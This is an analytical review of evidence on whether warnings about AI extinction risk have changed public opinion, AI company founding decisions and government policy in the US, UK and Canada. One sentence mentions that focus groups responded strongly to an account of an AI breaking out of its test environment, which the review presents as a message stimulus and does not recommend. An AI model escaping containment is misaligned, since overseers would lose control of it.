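| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that other risks mattered more than AI. Many people said AI was nowhere near as bad as nuclear war or a pandemic, which the statement had listed alongside it. Others named climate change, which the statement had left out. Among those younger than the median age, 43 percent mentioned other priorities, compared with 28 percent of older people. Some who disagreed still wanted AI to be controlled, so a warning that didn't compare AI to other risks may have won more support. Moss and Sleegers point out that nobody has shown this, and that a comparison could also help by making clear that the signatories meant something worse than job losses.

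People who answered "not yet" often treated that as a complete argument. One wrote that Siri could not even take dictation reliably. This objection depends on how good AI is, and AI has improved greatly since 2023, so some of these people have probably changed their minds without hearing from an advocate. Advocates can contribute more on the question of control. Several people thought that a program can do only what its programmers tell it to do, a misunderstanding that Yudkowsky and Soares spend the early part of their argument trying to correct.

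Moss and Sleegers acknowledge that the reasons people give in a survey may be rationalisations. Someone who dislikes being frightened will probably write that other issues are more pressing.

### Leading with nearer harms

Some campaigners have concluded that they should not open with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want strict rules against catastrophic risks, but argue that human psychology explains why three years of prominent warnings have failed to mobilise the public. In their view, people avoid reminders of their own death and underestimate exponential growth, so rapid self-improvement by AI seems unreal to them. People also engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. A parent, for example, can imagine a teenager growing too attached to a chatbot much more easily than a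 superintelligence taking over.

Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend campaigning first on AI's harms to jobs and children. Public anger about those harms could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They admit that a legislature might satisfy angry parents with an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more.

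An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did noticeably better only among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth.

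This method forces people to choose, so it avoids the problem of respondents who worry about everything. But it produces only a ranking, which doesn't show whether the top message would persuade anyone to sign anything or whether the bottom one would still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been neutral. A better-written warning about extinction might not have come last. The psychological explanation has even weaker support, since Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI.

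A larger British trial complicates their advice. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Extinction again resonated least. Job loss was the harm people were quickest to raise themselves, but reading about it was among the least effective ways to make them willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain.

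The trial's oddest result is that reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. The Engagious groups responded similarly to the account of an AI breaking out of its test environment. Perhaps people need to see how AI could kill before they can believe it might kill everyone. If so, advocates have been right to talk about catastrophe, but many have done so without first explaining how AI could cause it.

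### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics think that warnings about extinction do damage even when they persuade people. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Lennard made the same complaint in September 2026. On this view, the public can worry about only so much, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs.

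Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts individuals from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of writing similar across groups.

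Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how people who read about existential risks differed from the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, some of which would look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
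|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Seriousness of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
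| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven differences for immediate harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if warnings about extinction distracted readers from those harms. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in Study 2. It is the largest of the seven differences and only just misses significance after adjustment, so it deserves more attention than the article's title suggests, but it did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

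These are also the best estimates of how much a warning persuades ordinary readers, because they come from randomised experiments with thousands of people. The effect on readers' views of existential risk is real but small, roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale after reading five headlines. Part of it may come from reading anything alarming about AI, since the control group read nothing.

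Critics can reply that they meant distraction in institutions, not in individual readers. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend that time on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, makes this distinction. Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it leaves open what happens to political agendas, research money and regulators' time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes only that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

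The institutional version is harder to test, because that requires estimating what a whole government would have done otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one form of it, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment in AI might just as well increase scrutiny of its harms. Critics who blame advocates for the investment boom therefore have the same difficulty showing cause as advocates who take credit for public concern.

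### A large trial of the book or an interview

None of these studies shows whether a full-length interview or the book changes people's minds for more than a few hours. A good trial could show this, and an interview would be easier to test than the book.

Researchers would ask ordinary adults about AI weeks before showing them a video, among many unrelated questions so that the topic did not stand out. They would then randomly assign half to watch an interview with Soares and half to watch an equally long interview about something else. After a day, a month and six months, they would send follow-up surveys that looked unconnected to the video. In these, they would repeat YouGov's question about the end of the human race, ask people for their top two voting issues, and offer a chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a member of Congress.

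The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose about half the control group is concerned, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group then needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *d*²

people. For a five-point difference that is about 1,570, or 3,140 in total. If a third drop out before the last survey, the researchers must start with about 4,700. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average, and at that rate the first session would cost about $78,000. Shorter messages are cheaper to test: the budget in Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* allows $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each.

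Real audiences choose what they watch. To allow for this, researchers could ask participants before randomising them which of several interviews they would pick. They could then estimate the effect separately for people who would have chosen Soares, who resemble his actual audience, and for people who would have avoided him. Another group should watch the interview followed by a critic's reply, because AI Impacts' results reversed when it added counterarguments.

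The book's effect is harder to test, because researchers can't make people read 256 pages. They could mail free copies to a random half of the sample and compare all recipients, including those who never opened the book, with everyone else. Comparing only the readers would reintroduce self-selection. If a fifth of recipients read the book and it made them 10 percentage points more likely to be concerned, the two groups would differ by two points. Detecting that difference would take about 9,800 people in each group, even if nobody dropped out.

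A test of the messenger effect would probably need groups of a similar size, since the effects of two speakers delivering the same words are unlikely to differ by much more than a few points. The CAIS statement would suit such a test because researchers could truthfully attribute the same sentence to Hinton, Bengio, Altman or Amodei, chosen at random, and show another group the sentence with no name.

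## Accounts of influence on AI companies and on governments up to 2023

Polls and experiments would not detect a warning that persuaded one investor to fund an AI company. The main evidence for such decisions is what the participants say, checked against documents from the time. Participants forget things, and many benefit from a particular version of events. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, gave their accounts of its history in 2026 as opponents in a lawsuit.

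### How DeepMind met Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for *Ego, fear and money*. They report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who, together with his firm, invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. According to *Book Review*, a Substack summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass humans. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

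Records from the time fit this account. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page includes a talk by Legg on measuring intelligence and a 2009 panel with Thiel and Yudkowsky. A reporter for The New Atlantis heard Thiel say at that panel that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". So Yudkowsky and Thiel had appeared together before DeepMind existed, and Legg belonged to the same circle. Nobody recorded the introduction itself, but several accounts agree on it and none of the people involved seems to have disputed it.

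Whether the introduction mattered is less clear. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. He was so determined that he would probably have reached Thiel anyway, since Legg was speaking at the same conferences. Thiel would have been harder to replace, because few investors cared about AI in 2010. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, explains that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because hardly anyone else would. DeepMind may therefore have owed more to the community around the conference, which Yudkowsky had helped to build, than to one introduction.

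The community's role is also easy to exaggerate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later funded AI safety work, corrected the claim in the title of an online exchange, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He said he had missed the first funding round and ended up with about 1 percent of DeepMind.

Making an introduction is also different from persuading someone that AI is dangerous. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders were connected to Yudkowsky and believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its hope that a single careful team would build AI first.

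Accounts of DeepMind's sale to Google also differ on the founders' motives. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted on a ban on military use and an independent oversight board, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered them more money but refused those conditions. According to Mallaby, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality, and chose Google mainly for its computing power. Both accounts could be true, but the sale looks like a victory for safety only in the first.

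### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

In court in April 2026, Musk testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Page, a co-founder of Google, had supposedly told him that it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as the AI survived. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026), so he had good reason to describe its founding as an attempt to save humanity. He also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he later acknowledged that his own AI company was run for profit.

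The quarrel with Page almost certainly happened. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two guests from the party where it took place, date it to July 2015. But on 25 May 2015 Altman had already emailed Musk to say that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By late June Musk had agreed to Altman's outline for a laboratory. If the July date is right, the quarrel came too late to start the plan, though it may have made Musk more committed. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013, which would be early enough. Since the accounts differ by two years on the date, they may also be wrong about what the quarrel led to.

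The emails do support the more general claim that fear of Google's AI was part of the motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence, filed before the trial, that the two men agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook. The strongest rival explanation is that Musk wanted his own laboratory. He had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, but lost it to Google. Mallaby describes him as still bitter a year later, and Metz and colleagues list both his anger over DeepMind and his disagreement with Page as reasons for founding OpenAI. Musk could easily have been both frightened and jealous, and testimony cannot establish whether either feeling alone would have led him to found OpenAI.

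Musk was worried about AI before the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which often gets some of the credit for his concern. Around 2012, about two years before the book came out, he told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there and destroy them too. Musk was speechless, Metz and colleagues write, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. The book may have given Musk better arguments, but his fear seems to have come from Hassabis, who was building AI.

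The case for Bostrom's influence on Altman is stronger. In February 2015 Altman recommended the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he wrote to Musk. This sequence is consistent with Bostrom's influence, and Altman wrote the post before he had an AI company to promote. However, in an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes, Altman recalled that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. He may therefore have wanted to build AGI before he came to fear it, and the book may have given him a reason to act on that ambition.

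### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the tweet, treats it as a retort, because Yudkowsky had recently implied that Altman and his peers would bring about the end of humanity. The tweet is at least partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense, since it credits him with speeding up the thing he most wants to stop.

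Even if the tweet was teasing, its three claims could still be true. Altman wasn't at DeepMind in 2010, so his claim about it was secondhand, but the other accounts support him. He did take part in the decision to start OpenAI, so his word on that counts for more, but Musk gave an entirely different cause under oath. When Altman wrote "many of us", he could vouch only for people he knew. He also had something to gain, since the tweet presents OpenAI as the product of serious thought about danger and makes its fiercest critic partly responsible for the company.

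Later articles make the evidence look stronger than it is. DT Next and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* both quote the phrase about the decision to start OpenAI as evidence of Yudkowsky's importance, but it comes from a single tweet by Altman, and neither passage mentions that Altman may have been mocking him.

### Whether the warnings sped up the race

If Altman was right, Yudkowsky helped to cause what he feared. Yudkowsky took OpenAI's creation as a disaster. He said on a podcast that he had cried by himself late at night over it, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023). The argument that warnings accelerated AI runs as follows:

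1. Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind find money when few others would fund it.
2. Musk invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI, then bragged about it to Page, which may have prompted Google to buy the company.
3. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI so that Google would not control AI alone.
4. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls.
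5. In 2022 OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

The second and fifth steps come from Mallaby's history, as the LessWrong review recounts it. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." At several of these steps, people trying to make AI safer added another competitor. MIRI's staff had long kept quiet for fear of doing this. Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that those who say they are most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it.

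The usual reply is that these companies, or others like them, would have arisen anyway. In 2012 Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy, and then auctioned themselves. Baidu, Google and Microsoft bid until Hinton stopped the sale at $44 million and went to Google. The bidders wanted the technology because it worked, and the auction took place two years before Bostrom published his book. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind, partly because he found it too mainstream. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

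Curiosity was another motive that did not depend on the advocates. Mallaby quotes a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research in that case, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

This reply is convincing about whether powerful AI would have been built, but less so about when. Google had the money and the researchers, yet it rushed out its own chatbot only after ChatGPT succeeded. Without a smaller rival, it might have waited another year or two. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, because Musk and Altman seem to have started theirs for personal reasons unrelated to competition from China.

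The advocates probably brought the AI race forward somewhat, mostly through OpenAI. The testimony is not enough to determine how much of the blame belongs to Yudkowsky or Bostrom and how much to Musk's resentment of Google. This is the most consequential effect before 2023 that anyone has plausibly attributed to the advocates, and it was contrary to their aims.

### A question at the White House

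On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, Peter Doocy of Fox News brought it up at a White House press briefing. Advocates and journalists have often cited the exchange as a sign that the argument had reached the top of government, but it looks less impressive in the official transcript (White House, 2023).

Doocy began with the pause letter. He said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the administration had released the previous October, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Reporters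 and Jean-Pierre laughed. Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She answered that there was a comprehensive process. When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she mentioned the process for a fifth time and thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of an American journalist.

TIME overstated its own article's effect when it later wrote that Yudkowsky's essay had prompted discussion in the briefing room of the administration's plan on AI. Jean-Pierre had already described the plan in reply to the question about the letter, and she added nothing further when asked about the essay. The plan was older than ChatGPT and dealt with matters such as civil rights. The exchange shows that the article reached a White House correspondent within a day and that the press secretary had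 no answer ready about extinction. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means the end of everyone on Earth* (Asher, 2023) led with her laughter.

It may have mattered more to Yudkowsky than to the government. He told TIME (2023) that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" when he began giving interviews that February, and that he "doubled down" because people listened. He later appeared on the podcast of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas.

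Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself, heard cloned voices, and found more to worry about in the new *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed's account doesn't prove that these experiences influenced the order, but it is no weaker than most of the testimony that credits an open letter. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

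### Britain in 2023

The British government did more than any other in 2023 to put extreme risks from AI on the international agenda. The order of events helps show what could have influenced what.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots |
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
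| 13 April | The Financial Times publishes Ian Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce an initial £100 million |
| May | Hinton leaves Google; Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
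| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as the taskforce's chair |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

Neither the letter nor the essay can have inspired the taskforce, because ministers announced it before either appeared. Its original purpose was also broader than safety. Carter's *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced* lists building "sovereign capabilities", meaning Britain's ability to develop such systems itself, as the first aim for the money, and mentions safety afterwards.

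By June, the UK government was putting safety first. Its *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) said that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and placed his appointment in the context of the CAIS statement's warning of extinction. The emphasis shifted between April and June, so the warnings made in May could have contributed to the change.

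The choice of Hogarth is also evidence. He was a plausible candidate whatever his views, as an investor who had co-founded a concert website and co-written an annual report on the state of AI. But many British investors knew about AI, and the government picked one who had called for slowing AI development in a national newspaper two months earlier, so officials must at least have found his views acceptable. In his statement on taking the job, which FE News carried, Hogarth called AI safety a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

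Sunak's public explanations are ambiguous evidence of the advocates' influence. IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research* quotes him saying that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely, a generic remark that any prime minister might make about any technology. After the CAIS statement appeared, he told reporters that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that the government was looking at it very carefully. In a speech a week before the summit, he quoted the statement itself, then added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk. The signatories had clearly reached him and given him words he could use, but a politician who had decided on a summit for other reasons would also have found those words convenient. Sunak has since taken advisory jobs with Microsoft and Anthropic, which is a reason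 to trust his 2023 statements over his later recollections.

The strongest rival explanation is national ambition. Sunak wanted Britain to lead in AI, and although it could not outspend the United States or China, it could host a summit. He had also just met the heads of three leading AI companies, all of whom then signed the CAIS statement, so he may have been listening to them more than to Hinton or Hogarth. And ChatGPT would have forced governments to do something anyway. The European Union was already adding rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act. The advocates can more credibly claim to have shaped the form of Britain's response. Without their warnings, an event about productivity or misinformation would have been the more obvious choice.

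Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, divided the credit similarly. CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) quotes him saying that recent advances and scientists' expressions of concern had together "made governments receptive". Hinton's case shows how hard it is to separate the two, because the technology had alarmed him before he alarmed other people. According to Fortune (2026), he told The New York Times that he used to think general AI was decades away and had revised his estimate down.

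At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but it set no limits on anyone. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models and has outlasted Sunak's government. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The organisers of the later summits in Paris and New Delhi dropped "safety" from the title.

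Under a later prime minister, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced another AI taskforce, chaired by the scientist Patrick Vallance. Its stated aims are growth, prosperity and better public services. Officials said it would put AI "at the very centre of government" for the first time, although Hogarth had reported to the prime minister in 2023.

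## Briefings of lawmakers and their public statements, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 most politicians came across warnings about extinction from AI in the news. In late 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded to prevent the development of superintelligence, began asking British lawmakers for individual meetings. Its staff explain the danger and then ask the lawmaker to publicly support a short statement. ControlAI publishes how many lawmakers it has met and how many have signed, so outsiders can calculate the share who signed, which nobody can do for an open letter.

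### How a briefing works

Leticia García Martínez leads the British campaign. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she explains that she writes to politicians with no known interest in AI and keeps writing until they answer. She then meets them for about 45 minutes, usually with a colleague. Between 80 and 85 percent of the politicians she met knew AI mainly as a chatbot for simple tasks, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Few of the politicians had staff with time to read about AI.

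She found that politicians challenged her if she just told them that AI might cause extinction, so she quotes the CAIS statement, hands over the list of signatories, and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. She also brings newspaper articles about AI risk, which lawmakers often ask to keep. Politicians are polite to visitors, so she disregards compliments and counts actions, such as signing the statement or introducing her to a colleague.

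Parliamentary staff had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 British politicians had done so by February 2026, according to García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. However, a politician who thinks extinction very unlikely could honestly sign the text. Signatories agree that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is true. They also agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI, which the Labour Party made in its 2024 manifesto.

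ControlAI asks more of its Canadian signatories. By signing the Canadian text, *Campaign Statement*, they call on Canada to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI".

### The Canadian campaign

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Bengio, runs the Canadian campaign alone. Writing as Ishual (2026), he reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that since July 2025 he has briefed over 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each, including more than 100 members of the House of Commons and more than 20 senators. That is nearly a third of the two chambers' members, who number about 428 by his count. More than 40 publicly support the statement.

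Dividing the 40 supporters by the 135 lawmakers briefed gives about 30 percent. But one of the thirteen entries on ControlAI's list is Martin Champoux, who signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party that won 22 seats in 2025. By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reported more than 30 Canadian supporters. The simplest explanation for the difference is that this total counts every Bloc MP.

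If so, about half of the 40 supporters joined through a single party's decision. Counting the Bloc once leaves about 20 decisions to sign, or 15 percent of the 135 lawmakers briefed. That figure is somewhat too low, because the 135 presumably include some Bloc MPs, who should be counted once there too. Winning over a whole party is a bigger political achievement than winning over one backbencher, but it isn't evidence that 20 people each changed their minds after a briefing.

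### The British campaign

The fullest British figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). Two members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

| | Canada, to November 2026 | Britain, to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of campaign | 16 months | 16 months |
| Staff briefing lawmakers | 1 | about 3 |
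| Briefings | over 135 lawmakers | over 160 meetings |
| Public supporters | over 40 | 125 |
| Supporters ÷ briefings | about 30% | about 78% |
| Conversion rate reported | – | 48.5% |

The two British percentages differ because the 48.5 percent figure excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting started. If 160 politicians had meetings and 48.5 percent of them signed as a result, meetings account for about 78 supporters, and the other 47 or so signed without being persuaded in one. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports 112 supporters and more than 150 lawmakers briefed. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 75 percent, which would greatly overestimate how often a briefing persuades a lawmaker.

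The Canadian campaign's lower figure does not show that Buteau is less persuasive. He asks for a prohibition instead of regulation that the government has already promised, and his statement became public only in June 2026, almost a year after his first meeting.

### Who agrees to a meeting

Even the 48.5 percent does not measure the effect of a briefing, because politicians choose whether to attend. Suppose that 20 percent of a parliament would sign the statement if simply asked, and that 60 percent of these sympathisers accept a meeting, compared with 20 percent of other members. Sympathisers who attend then make up 12 percent of the parliament (0.2 × 0.6) and other attendees make up 16 percent (0.8 × 0.2), so 43 percent of the audience are sympathisers (12 ÷ 28). ControlAI could therefore report a conversion rate of 43 percent without its briefings having persuaded anyone.

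These numbers are invented, but the British politicians who signed without a briefing show that such sympathisers exist. Writing to every politician prevents ControlAI from picking friendly ones, but the problem remains because uninterested politicians can still ignore the emails.

The rate also rose as the campaign went on. By May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed supported the campaign, and a year later nearly one in two did. If 23 of the first 70 signed and 78 of all 160 did, then 55 of the last 90 signed, or about 60 percent. ControlAI's staff may have become better at explaining the problem. But García Martínez also says that supporters began introducing colleagues, and people usually introduce colleagues they expect to be receptive. Some lawmakers briefed early may also have signed late.

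The briefings seem to have persuaded some lawmakers. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, writes that lawmakers who had never heard of the danger often left as supporters. Some will also have been persuaded but refused to sign, especially ministers, who cannot freely campaign against their own government's policy, so the published rate would understate how many were persuaded. ControlAI could measure the effect by inviting politicians in random order and comparing everyone it had invited, including those who declined, with everyone still on the waiting list.

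### What followed the signatures

ControlAI took about thirteen months to pass 100 supporters, in December 2025, gaining nearly eight a month. It then gained about 25 more by May 2026, or five a month. In August its website still gave the total as "over 125", though the figure may have been out of date. García Martínez thinks support began to spread by itself after the first 40 or 50 signatures, and wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the supporter counts don't show this. The message could still have spread in other ways, for example through debates.

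lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest in recent political history. The comparison depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the 93 at Westminster are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, also recruited about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 in twelve months. lgonza can fairly reply that the public already knew about climate change and the European Union, while few people had heard of superintelligence. A majority of the public also wanted that referendum before the People's Pledge began.

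The clearest result in Britain is an amendment proposed in March 2026 by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign. It would give ministers the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the text, and MPs from three parties sponsored it. We know who wrote the amendment and how they came to work together, so it is much better evidence of influence than a signature. But the Commons had not considered it by early May. Two debates in the House of Lords also followed the campaign, one about an international moratorium.

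ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while AI companies meet ministers. lgonza found at least 530 documented meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI.

Advocates have received more attention from Canadian lawmakers than action from the government. ControlAI has testified before two Senate and two House committees. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, by another nonprofit working on AI policy there, reports that many parliamentarians and officials expressed sincere concern after briefings, but that superintelligence "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa". When asked in September 2026 whether AI posed an existential risk, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, answered only that "we take all the risks seriously", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking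 about an existential threat from AI?* (2026).

### Contacts with American politicians before September 2026

Advocates held private briefings in Washington before ControlAI's campaign. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath describe how one advocate held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The CAIS statement came out in the middle of that period, so private and public persuasion already overlapped.

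MIRI wrote in December 2025 that its chief executive Malo Bourgon, Soares and its governance researchers had handled most of its contact with policymakers. Yudkowsky was not on that list, although he had appeared on Representative Dan Crenshaw's podcast in 2023. MIRI reported that "various" members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and that its staff found their conversations more productive than a year before. It did not name the members or describe what they had done differently, and it was asking for donations at the time. It also said that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action.

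Brad Sherman is the easiest member of Congress to connect with the book, because he held it up at a hearing in January 2026. But he is a poor example of someone it converted, because he had already been saying that humans might fare as badly against a more intelligent species as the Neanderthals did against us.

Bernie Sanders gave the advocates a much larger platform on 30 April 2026, when he hosted a livestreamed forum called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation", with Tegmark on the panel. MIRI quotes Sanders as saying that, as a senator, he could tell viewers "unequivocally that there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), by two longstanding critics of AI hype, called the panel the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism". Bender and Hanna disagree with MIRI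 about whether Sanders's position is good news, but both sides treat him as having accepted the advocates' argument. It is unclear from the forum alone whether Tegmark and others persuaded him or he invited them because he already agreed.

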